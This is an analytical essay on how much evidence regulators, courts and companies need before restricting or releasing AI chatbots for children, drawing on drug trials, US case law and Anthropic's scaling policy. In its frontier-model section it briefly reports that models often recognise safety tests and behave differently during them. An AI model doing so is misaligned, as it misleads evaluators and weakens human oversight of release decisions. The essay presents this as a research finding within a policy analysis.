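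This test would usually distinguish good chatbots from bad ones. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.1% would pass on the first attempt about 95% of the time. One with a true rate of 1% would be closed to children immediately about 84% of the time and would almost never pass.

Without the default for missing data, a company with bad results would do best to deliver them late. The auditor should also decide which conversations mention suicidal thoughts, because a company could otherwise leave out the worst ones. A company with fewer than 2,000 such conversations could make up the difference with simulated ones, though these would be weaker evidence.

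The 0.5% limit is a value judgement, and legislators would have to weigh the harmful replies against what teenagers lose when a chatbot closes. A trigger based on incidents can't detect a gradual loss of friendships. To detect that, a law could require an independent study by a fixed date and halve the default daily time limit if the study is late.

### Objections from critics and companies

A critic who favors precaution can object that Adam's Law uses children as test subjects. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis quotes an MIT Technology Review article that calls AI companionship a "giant, real-world experiment". In a medical trial, parents would have to consent and an independent committee could stop the trial. Adam's Law requires neither. A 13-year-old who starts using a small company's chatbot in July 2027 will be 17 or 18 before the company must have an audit.

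Defenders can reply that most teenagers already use chatbots, so a ban would leave many of them on services that ignore the law, where researchers would learn even less. This is a good argument for allowing chatbots while studying them, but it does not justify allowing them without a study. A binding trigger would partly answer the objection by giving somebody the power to end the experiment. The objection remains strongest for young children who have not started using these products.

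The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, considers audits and yearly risk assessments a disproportionate burden on small companies, according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis. TechNet, a trade group, argues that outside audits are expensive, expose sensitive information and do not necessarily make products safer than thorough internal testing would. It also objects that fixed time limits override the risk assessments meant to fit safeguards to each product.

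Legislators made concessions by requiring audits every two years instead of yearly, letting a company assess similar chatbots together, and exempting companies with yearly revenue below $500 million from audits until 2032. The exemption makes financial sense because, if an audit cost $1 million, a company at that threshold would spend 0.1% of its yearly revenue on audits, while a startup with revenue of $5 million would spend 10%.

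But a small company's chatbot can be as dangerous to each user as a large one's. According to a legislative cost analysis, there are an estimated more than 100 companion apps worldwide, and the number of companies the law would cover in California is unknown. The exemption probably includes many companies that offer only companion apps. Requiring audits above a certain number of child users would match the risk more closely, and a fee on the largest companies could help smaller ones pay for the audits.

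## How much proof courts demand

A legislature can decide how much evidence it needs to regulate a children's product, but a court may later require a different amount. American companies often challenge these laws as restrictions on speech, and the state must then defend its evidence. When a family sues a company over an injury, the family has the burden of proof.

| Legal question | Who carries the burden | What is enough |
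|---|---|---|
| May a state restrict speech because of its content? (strict scrutiny) | The state | Strong evidence of an actual problem, and no less restrictive way to solve it |
| May a state burden speech for reasons unrelated to its content? (intermediate scrutiny) | The state | A reasonable prediction of harm, and a rule that goes little further than it needs to |
| May a state restrict material that the law does not protect as speech? (rational basis) | The challenger | The state wins if its judgement was not irrational |
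| Did a product injure this person? | The injured person | It probably did |
| Did a company deceive its customers? | Whoever sues, often a state | It probably did, usually without proof that a particular customer was injured |

### Violent games, toy commercials and age checks

In 2005 California banned the sale and rental of violent video games to under-18s. The US Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The majority held that games are protected speech, like books and films, so the law had to pass strict scrutiny. California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to children, but argued that legislators could predict one from competing psychological studies. The majority replied that the state "bears the risk of uncertainty" and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

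Nearly all the studies were correlational, and the effects were small. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The psychologist whose research California relied on also found the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons, which the state did not restrict. Better proof of causation alone would not have been enough to uphold the ban, because California also needed to show that games did more harm than the media it left unrestricted. This requirement is close to Martin Casado's demand that regulators identify AI's marginal risk.

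Judges do not put a number on strict scrutiny, but if the state loses whenever the evidence is ambiguous, the threshold must be above 50%. In the formula from decision theory, a threshold of 80% would mean that judges consider wrongly restricting speech four times as bad as missing a harm. A precautionary regulator considers missing a harm worse. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the result in *Brown* but not the reasoning, warned that some effects of new technology "will become apparent only with time".

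Canada's Supreme Court was more deferential in *Irwin Toy v. Quebec* (1989), in which a toy company challenged Quebec's ban on advertising to children under 13. The court upheld the ban 3–2. The majority relied partly on the FTC staff's 1981 report, whose evidence that children cannot understand commercials was strong only up to age six. It held that legislators weighing conflicting science may draw a reasonable line and judges should not second-guess it. Quebec still carried the burden of proof, but it had to meet a much lower standard than California did.

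The US Supreme Court also accepts less evidence for some laws about children. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it voted six to three to uphold a Texas law requiring age checks on websites with a large share of sexual material harmful to minors. States may keep such material from children without proving that it harms them, so the dispute was mainly about the burden on adults. The majority considered that burden incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny. The ruling would probably help a state defend age checks for sexually explicit chatbots, but it offers less help with chatbots that only act as friends, because the law has no tradition of keeping friendly conversation from children.

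### State social media laws since *Brown*

Until 2026, federal judges blocked most state laws that restricted children's social media accounts, and some judges still do. *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit* (Kalau, 2026) describes a February ruling against a daily limit for under-16s. The judge wrote that even if the law would work, the test is whether a less restrictive alternative exists. Stronger evidence of harm might therefore not have saved the law. In June a judge blocked Nebraska's rules on age checks and parental consent but kept a requirement for a dashboard that lets parents monitor a child's account, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).

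Ohio had more success with a law that requires social media companies to get a parent's consent before a child under 16 opens an account. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a challenge from NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, Google and TikTok. Judge Eric Clay applied strict scrutiny and found that the law passed. He acknowledged that much of the evidence shows only correlation, but he considered it stronger than California's evidence in *Brown* because the Surgeon General and other researchers had linked social media to serious harms such as depression. He also counted it against NetChoice that it had not produced evidence that other media have the same effects, whereas in *Brown* a gap in the evidence had counted against the state.

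No other judge joined that reasoning. Judge Alice Batchelder voted for Ohio because she thought NetChoice had not met the special requirements for challenging a whole law. Judge Kevin Ritz dissented, partly because nobody had explained how a single act of consent would prevent lost sleep or depression once a child was online.

In *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, Calvert (2026) objects that Clay dropped the requirement for a direct causal link. Mike Masnick, of the technology site Techdirt, adds that the Surgeon General's report contains no causal evidence of harm. The critics seem right that Ohio's evidence would not have met the standard in *Brown*. A lack of proof that social media is safe can justify precaution but does not prove harm. Clay's better argument is that Ohio, unlike California, did not try to keep any particular kind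 of material from children.

A different appeals court went further in October 2026, letting Florida bar children under 14 from social media with addictive features. The court reasoned that the law does not regulate content (The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026)). It also lifted a block on Georgia's law, which requires platforms to check every user's age and get parents' permission for under-16s (MediaPost's *Court Lifts Block On Georgia Parental Consent Law* (2026)). If other courts agree, the wording of a law may matter more than the quality of the studies behind it. A state could then restrict autoplay on evidence too weak to justify restricting violent videos.

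The Supreme Court has not settled the matter. In July it let Texas require parents' consent for most app downloads by under-18s while lawsuits continue, but it gave no reasons, according to NPR's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (2026). MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026) reports that NetChoice is preparing to ask the Court to review the Ohio ruling.

### How chatbot laws might fare

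No court appears to have ruled yet on a law restricting children's use of chatbots, and it is unclear whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech. In May 2025 the federal judge in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI said she was not prepared at that stage of the case to decide that they do. The first ruling on AI output may come from a dispute about images. Masnick reports that xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has sued to block a Minnesota ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs.

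If chatbot replies are protected speech, parts of New York's law will be hard to defend. The bans on flattery and personal opinions depend on what the chatbot says, so a judge could apply strict scrutiny. The best evidence on flattery comes from short experiments with adults, and a lawyer for the industry would ask why the state allows flattering characters in novels and games. The limit on memory looks more like a rule about design, so the state might need less evidence to defend it.

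Courts can also block rules that only require companies to produce evidence. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of an earlier California law that made online companies assess the risk of exposing children to harmful material, because the requirement forced them to express opinions about speech. The risk assessments in Adam's Law cover harms such as psychological injury and loss of privacy, which may make them easier to defend, but a company could still raise the same objection.

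### Harm to one child and harm to many

In an injury case, the family must show on the balance of probabilities (above 50%) that the product caused the harm. In the decision formula, this threshold means that a false alarm and a missed harm count as equally bad.

A product can injure many children even if no family can meet that standard. Suppose a chatbot raises the suicide rate among its users from 10 to 12 per 100,000 a year. Two of every 12 users who die by suicide would have lived without the chatbot. If nothing else distinguishes the cases, the probability that the chatbot caused any particular death is 17%. Every family would therefore lose, even if the chatbot caused dozens of deaths a year.

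A family relying on statistics alone wins only if the product more than doubles the risk of harm. The Surgeon General's report cited a doubled risk of poor mental health among heavy social media users. Even if social media fully explained that increase, the probability that it caused a particular heavy user's poor mental health would be exactly 50%, and the family must show more than 50%.

Families therefore rely on evidence about one child, such as chat logs and medical records. This evidence can raise the probability for that child far above 17%, but a verdict based on it provides little information about anyone else. A company could lose a lawsuit over a suicide its chatbot caused even if the chatbot prevented more suicides than it caused.

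### The social media verdicts

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman when she was a child (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026)). The jury faulted the companies for designing their services to be addictive, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Suing over design helps plaintiffs get around a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The judge let the $6 million award stand in June (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)). The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury had found against Meta in a case the state brought under its consumer-protection law.

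The Los Angeles verdict does not contradict the National Academies' conclusion that research had not shown that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. The jurors had to decide what had probably happened to one person, whose lawyers had good reason to choose a strong case for an early trial. The verdict is still some evidence that serious harm can happen, because the jurors heard far more about her than a survey would record.

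A single $6 million award gives a large company little reason to change its product. A study that the Sixth Circuit cites estimated that six platforms together earn $11 billion from advertising to American children. But families and school districts have filed thousands of similar claims, and 2,000 such awards would total $12 billion.

### The lawsuits over chatbots

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. The judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle her case and those of several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had probably caused Setzer's death. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and their case does not appear to have reached a verdict.

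In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults, Levy reports. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) adds that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. A deception claim is easier to prove in one respect, because the states would not need to show that ChatGPT caused a particular teenager's death. The claim depends largely on what the company said and whether it was true. Advertising a product as safe can also weaken a company's position, since American regulators generally expect it to have evidence for such a claim before making it.

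### Lawsuits as a source of evidence

Before a trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. In November 2025, Reuters reported on court filings that described an internal Meta experiment from 2020, which the public learned about only because of a lawsuit. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta then ended the research and kept the results to itself. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. A one-week study is weak evidence about children, but its result points the same way as those of later deactivation experiments.

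Documents that emerge in this way are a biased sample, because opposing lawyers look for the most damaging emails and the company's lawyers answer with the most flattering ones. The prospect of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to avoid such research, a problem that Casper and colleagues' documentation rules are meant to address.

Nonnecke (2026), in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, calls courts "fundamentally reactive" because they provide remedies only after somebody has been hurt. She wants Congress to require companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to children. Companies would then have a duty before any injury, though courts would still decide afterwards what was reasonable. Litigation is especially poorly suited to slow harms, since hardly any family will sue because a child has slightly fewer friends than she might have had. The young woman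 in Los Angeles was an adult by the time she won, and the appeal could take years more.

A settlement can also keep evidence from coming out. Snap and TikTok settled with the same young woman before her trial, so their executives did not have to testify. Character.AI settled the Garcia case before a jury could see the company's records. But a settlement can require disclosure if the party suing insists on it. Minnesota's 1998 settlement with the tobacco industry required the companies to make millions of pages of internal documents public, and researchers still use them. The eight states suing OpenAI could ask it to release its internal safety research in the same way, with children's names and conversations removed.

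## Staged approval in medicine

Drug regulators demand evidence before a drug is sold, whereas lawsuits begin after an injury. Regulators let more people take a drug as the evidence grows. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs this system in the United States, and Gaia Bernstein's proposal for approving AI companions borrows from it.

| Stage | Typical number of people | Main question |
|---|---|---|
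| Phase 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Which doses are safe enough to study further? |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work, and what are its common side effects? |
| Phase 3 | About 300 to 3,000 patients | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? |
| After approval | Everyone who takes the drug | Does it cause rare or slow harms? |

A drug that seriously injures one person in ten should injure two to ten of the 20 to 100 volunteers in phase 1, so the harm can be found before the drug reaches a million patients and injures 100,000 of them. Trials can miss rarer harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. Doctors and companies keep reporting suspected side effects after approval, and the FDA can add a warning, restrict who gets the drug or press the company to withdraw it.

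Large trials also have stopping rules, which researchers write before they enrol anyone. At set times, an independent committee compares the groups, while patients and their doctors still don't know who is taking the drug. Each extra check raises the chance of a false alarm. If a drug has no effect and the committee tests for one five times at the usual 5% level, it will find a significant difference at least once in about 14% of trials. Most rules therefore require stronger evidence at the early checks. Committees often stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence than they would need to stop it for benefit, which makes sense if missing a harm is the worse mistake.

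### The children whom trials left out

For decades researchers kept children out of most drug trials, partly to protect them and partly because such trials were expensive and the market was small. So doctors gave children medicines that companies had tested only on adults, and guessed the dose. In the 1950s some newborns turned grey and died after doctors gave them more of the antibiotic chloramphenicol than their livers could break down. The paediatrician Harry Shirkey later called children "therapeutic orphans".

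When children were excluded from drug trials, they still took the drugs, but nobody collected data on how the drugs affected them. Children who use general chatbots are in much the same position, since companies designed those products mostly for adults.

Congress responded in 1997 with a law that gave companies six more months without generic competition if they ran the paediatric studies that the FDA asked for. The Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act renewed this incentive in 2002. The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 lets the FDA require studies of many new drugs in children, although the agency can waive the studies or postpone them until the drug is already available to adults. Congress made the 2002 and 2003 laws permanent in 2012. Companies have added information about children to the labels of hundreds of drugs.

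The reward did not guarantee good studies. The Carlat Report's *Suicide Risk and Antidepressants* notes that a company only had to submit two studies that met basic design criteria. The company gained nothing from the extra work needed to show a difference between the drug and a placebo. A legislature that paid chatbot companies to study children would need to specify how large and careful the studies had to be.

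### The 2004 warning on antidepressants

Even so, the paediatric trials of antidepressants revealed a serious risk. In February 2004 an FDA epidemiologist, Andrew Mosholder, counted 54 serious suicide-related events among 2,298 young patients taking the drugs and 24 among those taking a placebo. Companies had classified such events inconsistently, so the agency asked specialists at Columbia University to reclassify them without knowing which patients had taken a drug.

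The FDA then pooled 24 trials of nine antidepressants in about 4,600 children and adolescents. According to Psychiatric Times' *Reexamining the Link Between Antidepressants and Suicidality in Children and Adolescents*, about 4% of those on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on a placebo. Nobody died by suicide. The risk ratio was 1.66 in the trials for depression and 1.95 across all disorders, with a plausible range of 1.28 to 2.98 for the latter according to *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians*.

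A single trial could easily have missed this risk. The average trial had about 190 participants, but a study needs roughly 1,140 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%. Regulators found the risk because they could combine trials, including unpublished ones, and count events the same way in each. Chatbot companies have no common definition of a harmful conversation, so nobody could pool their results this way today.

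In October 2004 the FDA ordered a "black box" warning, its strongest kind, for antidepressants, and later extended it to young adults. The drugs stayed on sale, but the agency wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely, which seems a proportionate response to the trial results. Scientific American's *Benefits of Antidepressants Outweigh Risk of Suicidal Behavior in Adolescents* describes a later analysis, in which doctors would have to treat about ten depressed young people for one to benefit, and 112 for one to report suicidal behaviour. About 11 patients would therefore benefit for each one who reported suicidal behaviour because of the drug. On these figures, treatment is worthwhile unless one such case is more than about 11 times as bad as leaving one depression untreated.

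What happened after regulators warned about antidepressants is still in dispute. *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidality in children and young adults* reports that prescribing fell within two years in the United States and some European countries. In Healio's *Youth suicide risk rose after FDA warned about antidepressants* (2024), Stephen Soumerai of Harvard says that adolescents' doctor visits for depression dropped by a third. The fall in prescribing may not have lasted everywhere. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* found only temporary changes in Britain and the Netherlands, where use of the main class of antidepressants doubled between 2000 and 2010.

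*Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) found 34 studies of the warnings' effects and relied on the 11 with the strongest designs. The one study that measured how closely doctors monitored patients found no sign that monitoring increased. Several found that young people received less mental health care, and marked increases in suicides and poisonings with psychiatric drugs followed. Soumerai and colleagues want the FDA to reconsider the warning.

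Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, had already criticised several of the studies behind this argument. One influential paper attributed a rise in American youth suicides during 2004 to the warning, although the black box appeared only in October of that year. Another used drug poisonings as a stand-in for suicide attempts. Two researchers whose work it cited to justify this measure replied that it was a poor one. Antidepressant use had also changed by less than one percentage point in the period studied. Christine Lu, who co-wrote that paper, also worked on the 2024 review.

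The trials are good evidence that antidepressants make some young people suicidal, and care fairly clearly declined after the warnings. It is much less certain that this decline caused more suicide attempts, because the studies compare periods in which many other things changed. But the possibility that it did is a reason to be careful with warning labels on chatbots, which many people regard as the mildest remedy. A regulator who adds a label should measure whether distressed teenagers then seek help from a parent or counsellor, or stop seeking help.

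The dispute also shows how a trial can miscount harms when patients in the comparison group start treatment. In a publicly funded trial with 439 depressed adolescents, ten of the 109 taking fluoxetine (Prozac) had suicidal events in the first 12 weeks, compared with three of the 112 on a placebo. A later paper on the same trial counted 12 events in the placebo group. Spielmans and colleagues point out that nine of those 12 patients were taking an antidepressant by the time of the event. A chatbot trial would have the same problem if children in the comparison group started using chatbots.

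### Adults in crisis and older people

Most of the antidepressant trials excluded people who were actively suicidal and gave the rest regular attention from clinicians. The absence of suicides may therefore be weak evidence about the risk to ordinary patients. Trials of therapy chatbots can mislead in the same way if they exclude the people most likely to be harmed.

The best-known such trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to provide psychotherapy. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either Therabot or a waiting list. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that users' depression symptoms fell by 51% on average, anxiety symptoms by 31% and concerns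 related to eating disorders by 19%.

Some of that improvement would have happened anyway, but Therabot users did better than people on the waiting list. That comparison is relevant to many patients because, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. But the trial does not show that Therabot works as well as a therapist, and its researchers warn that such systems can endanger users in a crisis unless clinicians oversee them. Newer trials of other mental-health apps have had mixed results.

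If Therabot were a drug, it would have roughly completed phase 2. The next step would be a larger trial comparing it with human therapy, followed by a trial in people at higher risk, with a clinician ready to take over.

Older people would need their own trials. Drug researchers have often excluded older patients with several illnesses, although these patients take many of the drugs. A regulator could have learned little from an average result for adults under 60 about the risk to Wongbandue, the man with cognitive problems whom a chatbot invited to a fake address. Researchers could enrol people with mild memory loss, involve a relative, and record how many participants come to believe the chatbot is human or agree to meet it.

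### Illinois and Utah

Two states have made nearly opposite rules for AI therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which the governor signed in August 2025, reserves therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for scheduling and records, but not to hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make treatment decisions or detect emotions. In OPEN MINDS's *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy*, the head of the state's licensing department says patients deserve real professionals, not "computer programs that pull information from all corners of the internet".

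Utah's HB 452, *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), allows mental-health chatbots. Every supplier must tell users that they are talking to an AI and must not sell users' health information. The law also describes testing before release and regularly afterwards to ensure that a chatbot's output poses "no greater risk" than therapy with a licensed human. ITIF praises this test and argues that chatbots should not have to meet higher standards than human professionals.

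However, the test is optional. A supplier gains a defence if the state accuses it of unlawful or unprofessional practice, provided it has adopted a written policy that covers the test, filed the policy with the state and followed it.

| Setting | Illinois | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Who proves | Nobody; good results do not lift the ban | The supplier, if it wants the legal defence |
| How strongly | The law sets no standard | No greater risk than human therapy, according to the supplier's own tests |
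| By when | No date | Before release and regularly afterwards |
| Meanwhile | No AI therapy; fines of up to $10,000 per violation | The chatbot stays available |

Illinois's ban would apply to Therabot even if it did well in further trials. A general chatbot whose maker never advertises therapy may fall outside the ban, even though distressed people confide in it and nobody has tested it as a treatment. The ban could therefore lead users to switch from the better-studied product to the less-studied one.

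Utah's standard is vague about how much evidence would meet it. If 1% of patients suffered a serious harm with either a human therapist or the chatbot, a trial would need roughly 1,550 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 2% rate for the chatbot. Such a trial would be about 15 times the size of the Therabot trial. Human therapy may also be the wrong comparison for people with no access to a therapist, who could benefit from a chatbot even if it is slightly riskier.

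### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has a more cautious arrangement for prescriptions. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI issues initial prescriptions for acne creams and gels to adults. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions daily after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample.

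ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that Nolla's AI can choose only from pre-approved treatments and does not handle severe acne. The company says clinicians agreed with over 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. However, the state cannot waive federal law, and the legal scholar Sara Gerke asks whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

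These patient numbers suit a low-risk treatment. If the AI makes no serious mistakes with 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 patients without one, it could be as high as 0.6%. That may be acceptable for an acne cream, but not for advice to suicidal people. The weekly samples may also miss rare errors. If the AI made one serious mistake in 1,000 prescriptions and the physician checked 50 of them, the physician would have only a 5% chance of finding it.

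An earlier Utah pilot shows that a stage of doctor review can last longer than the publicity suggests. Since December 2025, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including some for depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that doctors check the AI's output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. Fortune (2026) described the system as needing no doctor and reported physician groups' objections. But about three months into the pilot, a clinician still had to authorise every renewal, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

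By then the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. It also had no robust evidence of benefit, because most measures of benefit come in later phases of the pilot. Checking safety first is sensible, but until those results arrive the state can't tell what patients would lose if it ended the pilot.

Utah may soon write similar distinctions into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft, published on 24 November, that distinguishes between AI that only assists a clinician, AI that acts under an approved protocol before review, and AI that treats patients without meaningful review. Review would count as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluated each output for the specific patient before it reached that patient.

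### A staged release for a children's chatbot

A new companion chatbot for 13- to 15-year-olds could go through similar stages. It would first have to pass tests with simulated children. Children would then join trials only if they and their parents consented, and an independent committee could stop the trials.

| Stage | Children | What researchers measure | What pauses the release |
|---|---|---|---|
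| 1. Supervised use, 8 weeks | 100 | Harmful replies; a counsellor reads worrying conversations the same day | One reply that is sexual or encourages self-harm |
| 2. Randomised trial, 1 year | 8,000, half with the chatbot | Loneliness, friendships, sleep and suicidal thoughts | At six months, at least 25 more children with new suicidal thoughts than in the comparison group |
| 3. Limited release, 1 year | 100,000 | A random sample of 2,000 conversations about suicide; hospital visits for self-harm | 16 or more harmful conversations in the sample |
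| 4. General release | No limit | The same, plus yearly surveys of the stage 2 children for five years | The same, or missing data |

Stage 2 assigns whole classes to each group, so that friends start together. With 4,000 children per group, the trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a worsening of 0.1 standard deviations on a measure such as loneliness, after allowing for similarities between classmates and for about one family in eight dropping out. The chatbot moves to stage 3 only if the trial rules out a worsening of more than 0.1 standard deviations.

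Suppose that 2% of the comparison group, or 80 children, report new suicidal thoughts by the six-month check. The stopping rule would then pause a harmless chatbot about 2% of the time, and would pause one that raised the rate by half, to 3%, about 85% of the time. Similarities between classmates would make the rule slightly less accurate. If the suicide rate is 10 per 100,000 a year, about ten of the 100,000 children in stage 3 would die by suicide within a year even if the chatbot did no harm. The committee should therefore investigate every death but not stop the release automatically. If it does stop a stage, children who confide in the chatbot would need notice and other support.

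With recruitment and analysis, the first three stages would take about three years, so a child who was 13 at the start would be 16 before general release. If the chatbot is good, the delay would deprive children of its benefits. The delay is easier to justify for a product that children do not yet have. For general chatbots, which most teenagers already use, a company could instead release new features, such as long-term memory, in stages.

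### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Unlike a pill, a chatbot can change every week, so a company could not repeat a one-year trial after each change. The FDA partly addresses this problem for medical devices that use AI by letting their makers file a plan that lists the changes they expect to make and how they will test each one. A chatbot company could rerun its simulated tests after a minor update and return to stage 1 or 2 after changing the underlying model. Someone outside the company would have to decide which updates were minor, because small changes to a model's instructions can alter its behaviour considerably.

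The FDA also approves a drug for particular conditions, and the balance of risk and benefit depends on the condition. In the analysis that Scientific American describes, about one in four young people with anxiety benefited from antidepressants, compared with one in ten with depression. A chatbot has no such list of uses, and the same teenager may ask it about fractions and then about a dead grandparent. Nolla's acne system fits the drug model much better because it can do far fewer things.

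Drug companies also have a stronger incentive to run the studies, because six extra months without competition can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for a popular drug. Chatbot makers have no equivalent monopoly to extend, so a legislature would have to offer something else or require the trials.

Finally, a doctor chooses the dose of a drug, but a child decides how long to talk to a chatbot, and a lonely child may talk more when they feel worse. Researchers can partly solve this by randomly assigning children a daily limit of either 30 minutes or two hours. But minutes are a crude measure of dose, since an hour of algebra and an hour of confiding in a simulated friend may affect a child differently.

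## Evidence thresholds for releasing more capable AI systems

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, also have to decide what to release before they know how much harm it will do. A model with enough biological knowledge might help someone make a weapon, and one that finds unknown software flaws might help someone shut down a hospital. The formula for weighing a missed harm against a false alarm still applies, but frontier models are more like children's products in some ways than in others.

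| | AI products for children | Frontier models in general |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Usually one child at a time, sometimes fatal | Could kill many people in one event |
| Reversibility | A company can withdraw the product, but a child cannot repeat the lost years | A company can suspend a model it hosts, but nobody can recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) are public or stolen |
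| Who is exposed | Mostly the children who use the product | Also people who never use it |
| Warning from incidents | Good for dangerous replies, poor for slow harms | Small incidents give some warning, but the first large one could be the catastrophe |
| Comparison group | Children without the product, while there are enough of them | Available for measuring what a model can do, but not for measuring a global catastrophe |

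One reason for protecting children is that they cannot judge or avoid the risk for themselves. The same reason applies to everybody when a product can harm people who never chose it. For example, a parent can keep a talking bear out of the house, but nobody can opt out of an epidemic started with the help of AI.

The last row of the table is partly encouraging because researchers can measure how much a model adds to people's abilities by asking untrained volunteers to attempt laboratory tasks with and without it. But such a trial cannot measure how many people would use those abilities to attack someone.

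Suppose a government thinks there is a 2% chance that releasing a model would lead to a catastrophe, which it considers 1,000 times as bad as withholding a safe model. It should withhold the model if the chance is above about 0.1%. A clean result from safety tests that catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones would lower the chance only to about 0.4%. A clean result would justify release only if the tests caught more than 95% of dangerous models. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that models often recognise when they are being tested and can behave differently as a result, which makes clean results weaker evidence.

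Withholding a frontier model can also do much more harm than withholding a toy, because it may delay medical research or fixes for vulnerable software. If the catastrophe were only 100 times as bad as the false alarm, the threshold would be about 1%, and the same test result would justify release.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes an evidence dilemma: AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may impose rules that prove ineffective or unnecessary, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. *The AI evidence dilemma*, an article about the report in the newsletter One Giant Leap, adds that waiting may not produce perfect evidence.

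Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the biological risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long trial involving laboratory work, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Studies of children's chatbots can also become outdated before they finish.

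The dilemma is milder when a narrow precaution is available. Blocking detailed questions about making pathogens inconveniences some biologists but leaves the model available for other uses, so a developer can do it on fairly weak evidence, whereas withholding the whole model requires stronger evidence.

### Commitments tied to capabilities

One approach is to decide in advance which abilities will trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, the company would name a dangerous ability, test its models for it, and introduce stricter safeguards if a model had it. If the safeguards were not ready, it would pause development and release.

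This approach had some success. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, including classifiers, which are programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. It took this precaution without knowing for certain that its models had crossed the threshold. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause. We can use the four settings that describe rules for children's products to describe the changes in version 3.0 of the policy too.

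| Setting | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who proves | Anthropic | Anthropic, with outside review in limited cases |
| How strongly | Safeguards must keep risk at an acceptable level | A report must assess the risk and explain the decision to proceed; no pass mark |
| By when | Before the model reaches the next capability level | Every three to six months |
| Meanwhile | Pause, with an exception if competitors lack equivalent safeguards | Existing safeguards stay, and development may continue |

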